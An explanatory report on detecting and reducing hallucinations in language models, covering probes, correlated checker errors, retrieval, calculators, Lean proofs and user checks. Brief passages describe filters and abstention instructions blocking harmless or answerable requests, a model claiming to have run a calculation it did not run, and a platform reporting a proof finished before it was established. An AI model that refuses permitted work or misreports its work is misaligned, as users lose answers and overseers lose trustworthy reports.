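| Probe reading Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe together | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

Asking a model whether an answer has support, as NeMo's self-check rail does, worked much worse than reading the same model's hidden states. Asking scored at least 0.166 lower in AUROC for each of the four models tested. These models were small, though, and a leading model might judge better when asked.

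Two of the six models hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, and the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on those models. Part of the fall is due to hallucinations being rarer. Suppose 35% of answers are hallucinated, and a probe catches 76% of them, and 76% of the answers it flags are hallucinated. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, its F1 would be about 0.52 if only 10% of answers were hallucinated. The remaining drop suggests that the better models' errors were harder to detect or that the probe's cut-off no longer suited those models.

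### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second model helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

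If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the less accurate model shares all of the other's errors, that rises to 5%. A moderate correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors.

In tests using the models' text answers, pairs drawn from 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. Using probes instead reduced this to 9.1%, but the errors within a pair were no less correlated, so the improvement came entirely from greater accuracy.

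Pairing models from different families made little difference to shared acceptance. With one kind of probe, shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, even though the correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a developer choosing a checker, accuracy therefore matters more than which company made it.

Contradictions expose some shared errors. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more. One of those answers must be wrong, and a test can detect this without an answer key. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

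Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Adding hidden states from a second model raised the AUROC of their probes on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

The type of question probably explains some of the difference. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, while an open question allows many different wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions are in between, but models can still often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

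Better models may make this worse. In a comparison that included 349 models on one leaderboard, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

### Why adding more checks helps less than it should

A check that misses 20% of the 50 false answers lets 10 through. If a second check with the same miss rate is added, 2 get through if the two checks err independently, 6 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and all 10 if they miss exactly the same answers. The second check also blocks more correct answers. If either check can block an answer and their false alarms are independent, the number of correct answers blocked rises from 95 to about 180. With a correlation of 0.5 between misses, adding the second check therefore stops 4 more false answers and blocks about 85 more correct ones.

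Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, which is close to what a fact-checking rail does. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

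All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they all agreed, their answer was wrong about 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and some items divided them. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of how far the panel fell short of independent voting.

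Voting on answers has the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%, so a developer who measures how often two models fail together can still underestimate how often all of them do. Any method that selects one of the models' answers could get at most 94.8% of the 330 problems right.

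Combining checks that work differently can still improve detection. Adding a probe to LettuceDetect raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924, a larger gain than a probe got from a bigger observer.

### Wrong, conflicting and missing sources

A grounding check can't catch a mistake in the source, and if two sources disagree, it can pass either version. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested such cases with an automatic gate and three old OpenAI models. The gate gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1: agreement between three attempts (A), stability when the question is reworded (P), and the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source (C). It blocks the answer if

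1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Ten of the 50 test questions came with two contradictory sources, and the right response was to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually picked one source and relied on it, and the gate let 7 of the 10 answers through. These answers scored at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, so their total was at most 0.54, just inside the limit.

Hintsanen also tried instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The study counts an answer as a hallucination when the model should have abstained, and the instruction stopped all such answers from these two models. But both models then refused 10% of the answerable questions. Adding the gate to the instruction changed neither result. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combination reduced hallucinations from 3 in 50 to 2 in 50.

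The 10% rate of needless refusal comes from one question out of ten, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The study shows that the two methods fail on different questions, but it is too small to show how often.

HaluGate can only label an answer as unverified when it has no source to compare it with. Hintsanen's gate usually blocks the answer instead. When 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, were given without source text, it blocked 98–100% of the answers. The study counted every block as correct because the model had been given no evidence. But the questions have true answers, so a user would have lost any correct answers that were blocked.

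### Long answers

A long answer can contain a dozen correct details and one invented date. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each name, date and citation as the model writes. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. When it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, it caught 72% of the invented ones. On short trivia answers, it caught 95% at the same false-alarm rate.

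False alarms add up in long answers. If an answer contains 20 details, all correct, and each has an independent 10% chance of being flagged by mistake, the chance that none is flagged is only 12%. A developer who blocked every answer with a flag would lose almost nine in ten fully correct answers of that length. Marking the flagged details instead would keep those answers, but each would carry an average of two false warnings.

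The probes were trained to find invented details, so they may miss errors that wrongly link real details, such as crediting a real physicist with a prize that went to someone else. The labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet produced using web search, were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to interrupt Llama 3.3 70B partway through an answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff the researchers considered impractical for users who want both accuracy and help.

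### Strictness, usefulness and delay

Much of the evidence on excessive blocking comes from safety filters, which look for harmful content rather than false statements. Their rates of excessive blocking therefore can't be used as false-alarm rates for hallucination checks. But developers of hallucination checks also have to choose between blocking more true answers and letting more false ones through.

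*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared filters on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as some medical questions. The table gives F1 scores for one dataset of each kind.

| Filter | Harmless but suspicious-looking | Harmful | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.07 s |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 0.928 | 0.978 | 0.7–1.0 s |
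| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.4–0.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning first | 0.821 | 0.983 | 1.8–1.9 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.857 | 0.986 | 7.9–8.6 s |

Azure's perfect score on harmless requests means little, because Azure also let through nearly all the harmful ones in this dataset. Gemini shows the trade-off most clearly, since reasoning first made it catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones and take over three times as long.

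Taking longer doesn't always make a filter better at catching harmful requests. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it took more than three times as long as it did with a detailed prompt alone, and it scored slightly lower on both datasets. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no filter is best at everything. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the fastest filters in the comparison.

NVIDIA published a similar comparison on ToxicChat, a dataset in which 7.2% of the messages are harmful. Its self-check input rail, running on GPT-3.5, caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful. It must therefore have flagged about 35% of the harmless messages. Meta's Llama Guard flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless messages but caught only 44% of the harmful ones.

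How long a hallucination check takes depends mostly on whether a large model has to write more text. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The vLLM team estimates that having GPT-4 judge an answer takes 2–5 seconds and costs 1–3 cents, while HaluGate typically takes 76 ms.

Checking a finished answer adds another delay. Chatbots usually show text as they write it, but if a check can block the answer, they have to hold the text back until the end. vLLM puts typical writing times at 5–30 seconds, so users may notice this delay more than the time the check itself takes. A probe that runs while the model writes avoids most of this delay.

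### When a known error rate is acceptable

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* argues that the goal in medicine is to reduce risk through layers of safeguards, not to eliminate hallucination. Accepting some errors is easiest to justify when the domain is narrow, the sources are good, and a wrong answer does limited harm.

Suppose a bus company's bot gets 1,000 questions a week about refunds and lost property, and its answers go through the ordinary check from the first table. The bot delivers 865 answers, 10 of them wrong, and passes the other 135 questions to staff, who would otherwise handle all 1,000. The check blocks 95 correct answers, but those customers still get an answer from staff later. If a wrong answer usually costs the company the price of a ticket, the company can estimate the cost of ten errors a week and decide whether the bot is worth running.

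A narrow domain also makes repeated errors easier to find. Passengers ask many of the same questions, so an employee can check the bot's answers to common questions against the company's rules. A wrong answer that the bot gives every time will pass a consistency check, but someone who knows the refund policy will spot it at once.

The company has to measure the error rate on answers that its own bot delivers. If it audits 1,000 answers and finds 12 errors, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.1%. It should repeat the audit when the documents, the model or the passengers' questions change, because detectors often do worse on unfamiliar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on and at most 0.66 on new datasets.

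In a hospital, ten wrong answers a week could be far too many, so the choice of guardrails matters more there. The paper on clinical practice recommends measuring semantic entropy, drawing answers from approved sources, and having the model check its own work. Semantic entropy and self-checking both rely on the model that wrote the answer, so they may miss the same errors. Only the approved sources add evidence from outside the model.

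## How far do search, calculators, code and proof checkers help?

Search and other tools can make a model hallucinate less without making it decline more questions. A model that can look up a fact or pass a sum to a calculator doesn't have to choose between guessing and declining to answer. But the model still selects what to look up or calculate and usually rewords the result, so it can give a false answer even when the tool works correctly.

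### How a model looks something up

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means fetching relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. Chatbots that search the web work this way, and so do help desk bots that search their company's documents.

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how often an 80-year-old patient on a certain drug needs a blood test. In this invented case, a 2021 guideline said every month. A 2025 revision says every three months, but a footnote keeps the monthly test for patients over 75.

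The model first turns her question into a search query. If it searches for the drug's name and "blood test" but leaves out the patient's age, the results may not include the exception.

A search engine then ranks documents by how well they match the query. It can compare words or convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Neither method checks whether a guideline is still in force, so the 2021 version could easily rank first.

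Next, software selects passages from the top documents, because models can take in only a limited amount of text and long inputs cost more. The software might keep the main recommendation but leave out the footnote.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the selected passages and cites them. Here it can misread a passage, fill a gap from memory, or attach a citation to a sentence that the cited page doesn't support.

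If the footnote is dropped during selection, the answer "every three months" is grounded, because it matches the passage the model received. It is still wrong for this patient, and a guardrail that compares answers with retrieved passages would not catch the error.

### Short questions of fact

Search works very well for short questions with one clear answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. About 3% of that benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little left to gain. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions without search, it got 49% right. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but search must account for most of a gap that wide.

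Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with web search. The next table gives the accuracy of three models from late 2025, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
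| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two sets contain different questions, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the effect of search on any one model. But the gap between the best and worst of the three models shrinks from 46 points to 11. Search seems to make up for much of what a model hasn't memorised, which helps the models that have memorised least. Even so, each model failed to give a correct answer to at least 16% of the questions in the search set.

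### HalluHard: does the source support the claim?

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark because models with search had nearly solved the older tests. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and coding (200). Another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. The researchers prompt the tested model to support its factual claims with citations.

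An automatic judge running on GPT-5-mini then picks out individual claims and looks for the cited sources, using up to five searches per claim. It opens web pages and PDFs instead of relying on search snippets. It checks separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues give an example of a false claim with a correct citation. The claim is that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", and the citation has the right paper, authors and year. But the questions must have answers that don't change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

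The best system in the study was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which hallucinated in 30.2% of cases on average, compared with 60.0% without search. These rates are shares of the claims the judge checked, or of whole responses for coding, so they aren't comparable with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The table shows the rates for the two models Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

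| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where a correct answer depends on the details of particular documents. The rate rose slightly in two cells, but both increases are too small to mean much, given that each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses.

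A claim can be true and still fail, for example when a model correctly describes a treatment but cites a guideline that doesn't mention it. The rate of false statements should therefore be lower than 30%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates labelled just over 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, while the two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Any of the rates could easily be off by a few percentage points.

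All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. In the study, GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search had an average rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Real references, wrong contents

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately. The figures are percentages of claims, and a claim can fail in both ways.

| System | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
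|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed around four fifths of the wrong references from both models. It was much less effective at ensuring that references supported the claims, especially for GPT-5.2. Even if every claim with a wrong reference was also unsupported, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims cited a correct reference that didn't support them. This makes the near-disappearance of invented citations less reassuring, because a reader who finds that the cited paper exists may not check whether it supports the claim.

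One cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could find a paper's title, and perhaps its abstract, but they had to guess at the details. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2 did, and research papers less often, which probably explains part of the difference between them. An encyclopedia article is easier to read in full, though it may not contain what a specialist needs.

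Better software can fix that cause. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and more faithful reading of sources to reduce errors in detailed, cited answers. They are less hopeful about niche facts, because new ones keep appearing.

Errors also carry over between turns. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier mistake becomes one of its sources. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on questions that required citations but fell in coding, apparently because users' coding requests tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

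Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all settings. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

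Legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate. In 2023, several legal publishers advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of such products, publicly committing to their method before they saw any results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4, a general chatbot of the time.

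HalluHard takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from this study, and the lowest hallucination rate with search in its legal domain was 33.0%. The two studies' rates can't be compared to judge progress since 2024, because HalluHard counts individual claims over three turns and tested general models with web search, while the Stanford test covered products built on the publishers' own legal databases. Both studies show that a model with access to the law can still describe it incorrectly.

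### Letting a program do the sum

With search, the answer still depends on how the model reads a text. A calculator or a short program can produce the answer itself.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much interest she will pay on a loan of £12,000 over three years, at 6% a year with equal monthly repayments. Interest accrues at 0.5% a month on whatever she still owes, so the monthly repayment is

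12,000 × 0.005 / (1 − 1.005⁻³⁶) = £365.06

and the 36 repayments include £1,142 of interest in total.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | Does the tool prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the need | The model decides to use the calculator | It predicts a plausible figure instead | No |
| Translating the question | It sets up repayments on a shrinking debt | It charges 6% a year on the full £12,000 | No |
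| Running the tool | The calculator returns 1,142.28 | Very little | Yes |
| Reporting the result | The model gives the total interest as £1,142 | It swaps two digits, or calls this the yearly interest | No |

If the model gets the translation wrong, the calculator will still return 12,000 × 0.06 × 3 = 2,160 without reporting an error. That is nearly twice the right figure, and the user may trust it more because a calculator produced it.

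A model needs some ability to detect gaps in its own knowledge to decide when to search. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models tended to say they didn't know the invented ones and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to make a guess worthwhile. If models decide whether to search in the same way, they will skip the search when they have only partial information about the answer. Developers can avoid this by making the software search every time, but that delays answers to questions that didn't need a search.

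A model can also write that it has run a calculation when it hasn't. The calculator can't prevent that, but software that records every tool call can, by comparing the model's report with the record. This comparison requires no knowledge of loans.

### Functions that don't exist

Models sometimes write code that relies on packages or functions that don't exist. The coding part of HalluHard counts three kinds of such errors: installing a package that doesn't exist, importing something that a package doesn't contain, and calling a function or option that doesn't exist. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`. Pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, can read JSONL files, but the function for this is called `read_json`.

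Claude Opus 4.5 made at least one of these errors in 25.7% of its responses without search, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning did so in 32.2%. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate but didn't help Claude. Invented functions and options outnumbered invented packages. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because function names turn up often online, but the details of how functions behave usually appear only in full source texts.

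The judge in this test read the code but didn't run it. Running it would expose many of these errors, because Python stops with an error message when it reaches a function that doesn't exist. The model can then use the message to correct the call. This is a much better check than asking another model, which could mistake an invented function for a real one. An invented package is riskier, because an attacker may have published malicious software under the name the model made up. In that case, the installation will succeed and the attacker's code will run.

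But code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. For example, a program could mistakenly charge interest on the full £12,000 for all three years and still run.

### What a proof checker verifies

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of any tool in use. A *proof assistant* is a programming language for mathematics, in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. AI developers use Lean the most. Its kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms.

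Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches that intent. The reader also has to trust the people who wrote any imported libraries.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right and compiles without errors, but it is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

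People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone states the theorem only for whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true whatever it says about a, b and c, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

(The kernel can have bugs of its own, and Lean (2026) fixed one in July that could let a false theorem through.)

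### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of checked mathematics. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

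Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, records many mistakes by Claude. On the ninth day, the agents found a false statement, corrected it and finished that whole branch of the proof in under three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate result), and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a second false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

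In an ordinary written answer, errors like these could have stayed in the text and led to further errors. In Lean they only waste time, because a false lemma has no valid proof. The agents reviewed each other's statements to save effort. Without those reviews, the result would have taken longer but been just as reliable. Mathematicians working without a proof checker don't have this protection. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, other experts took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

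So a model that regularly makes false statements can still produce an answer without any, and without the usual loss of capability, since no one had managed a complete formal proof before. But this took a lot of computing. The agents wrote about six billion tokens. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the result, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

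The run also shows how a true report of finished work can mislead. The agents used a platform that checks each theorem separately and assumes that the other theorems its proof relies on are true. On the evening of the last day, it marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. But two theorems that relied on each other could both pass this check without either being established. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that this wasn't certain yet. The proof still needed an independent recheck, which would recompile everything from source and confirm that no theorem depended on itself.

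That was a careful answer to an excited questioner. It is weak evidence about how Claude usually reports its work, because Claude chose most of the excerpts in the log.

Fermat's Last Theorem is also an unusually good case because its statement is so short. It involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader who knows a little Lean can check its meaning in minutes. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, which human experts maintain. Nobody has to read the 29,511 theorems in between, because it doesn't matter if one of them differs from what its author intended, as long as the final theorem still follows.

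### The classification of finite simple groups

Other theorems can take thousands of lines just to state. One example is the theorem that lists every finite simple group. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

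The company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. The work improved on decades of expert reading by turning up problems in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 were more serious. The largest concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, used a different argument to avoid it.

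What the proof establishes depends on the definitions it uses. Stating the theorem requires defining every group on the list, and most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib yet. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that AI wrote. In mid-November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The argument has some force, though it sounds circular. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. The argument is weaker for definitions that are too broad, because a list with extra entries still contains every simple group, and a theorem saying only that every simple group is on the list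 would still be true. Only a person who understands both the groups and the code can rule out definitions that are too broad.

Lean code that comes with a paper may not cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a paper could easily assume that the main result was checked.

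*Formal Papers* is Google DeepMind's collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Google DeepMind states in a notice on the collection that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to the papers.

### Which tasks a model can hand over

A task is safe to hand over if the question is precise, the tool or source is trustworthy, and the result can reach the user unchanged.

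"How many days are there from 3 March to 19 October?" is nearly precise enough for a program to answer. The result is 230, or 231 if both dates count, so the answer should state which count it uses. No program could settle "Is this contract fair?", however the question is worded. A model can still use a program to work out parts of it, such as the total cost of the payments, but it has to judge fairness itself and may get that wrong.

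Whether a source is trustworthy depends on the question. A railway's live timetable is a good source for the time of the next train to Leeds. The hospital's document collection would be a good source for the nurse if someone had removed the 2021 guideline, and no improvement to the model could make up for leaving it in.

Developers can do the most about the last condition. If a customer asks for her bank balance, software can copy the figure from the account straight into the reply, so the model never retypes it. Software can also copy quotations from documents, but a summary requires the model to choose new words. Many of the unsupported claims in HalluHard arose this way, when the model described a real source wrongly.

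The program that Kalai and colleagues used as a counterexample, which relies on a database and a calculator, meets all three conditions. A general chatbot can handle some requests the same way, which makes it more reliable on them, and answer the rest as before, so its range doesn't narrow.

Sometimes a small change to the reply is enough. The chatbot could show the nurse the whole 2025 recommendation, including the footnote and the date, instead of telling her how often to test her patient. She would need a little longer to read it, but the model would have much less to get wrong.

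## What can users achieve by checking answers?

Users can catch many false answers, including some that guardrails miss, by comparing them with something the model didn't write. Asking a model to review its own answer is less dependable, and on some tasks it makes the answers worse. People rarely check, and courts have now dealt with more than 2,000 cases involving material that a model appears to have made up.

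### What each kind of check can find

| Practice | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for sources and open them | Invented references, and claims that the source doesn't support | Mistakes in the source, and better sources that the model left out |
| Ask again in a fresh session | Guesses that change from one answer to the next | Errors that the model repeats every time |
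| Ask a second model | Errors that only one of the models makes | Errors that both make |
| Tell the model to admit uncertainty | Some of the questions it would get wrong | Confident errors |
| Check a random sample | How often the system is wrong | Most individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
| Require a person's sign-off | Whatever that person checks | Whatever that person takes on trust |

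A source is useful as a check only if it comes from outside the chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that ChatGPT had written the copies as well.

Users can confirm that a source exists in a minute, but they have to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. In its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, warned that misdescribed cases may be more dangerous in the long run than invented ones because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

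A one-sentence instruction to admit uncertainty can make a model answer many fewer questions, as Zong and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini.

An organisation that produces too many answers to check them all can check a random sample. Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarise 10,000 claims, and an employee checks 150 summaries and finds 3 with errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but anything from about 0.4% to 6% is consistent with the sample. The employee can correct those three summaries, but perhaps 200 others with errors remain. If one summary in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, there is an 86% chance that the sample includes no such errors, so it makes sense to check the largest claims separately.

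### Asking the model to check itself

A model that reviews its own answer can repair an error or spoil a right answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both in 29 open models. Each model answered a question, saw its answer again with an instruction to reconsider, and replied a second time without any new information. If A is the share of first answers that were right, R the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and S the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

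(1 − A)R − AS

Two of the results show how much the effect of reviewing depends on A, the model's initial accuracy. On primary-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B got only 17% right at first. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19% of the right ones, and accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama 3.1 70B got 89% right at first. It also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were so many more right answers to spoil. At the 70B model's rates of correction and damage, reviewing lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 87%.

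Accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on the yes-or-no questions, in 10 of 28 on the maths problems, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five instructions on 11 models with the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request lowered it least, while instructions that pushed the model to switch changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A user who replies "That's wrong, try again" without knowing that the answer is wrong is therefore probably reducing accuracy.

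*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini Pro. Reviewing helped most on logic puzzles in which the model has to find values that make a formula true. It removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. A model can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle by substituting the values into the formula, so it doesn't have to rely on its own judgement of the answer.

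Expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam have no such shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain of about one percentage point. Stav and colleagues also found smaller gains in stronger models, which is consistent with the formula.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026 or obscure facts such as a stranger's birthday. Asking a model to review a birthday seems unlikely to help, since it has no better answer to substitute and no calculation to redo. But a user who sees both answers has an advantage over an automatic system, because she can treat a changed answer as a warning and look the fact up instead of accepting the second version.

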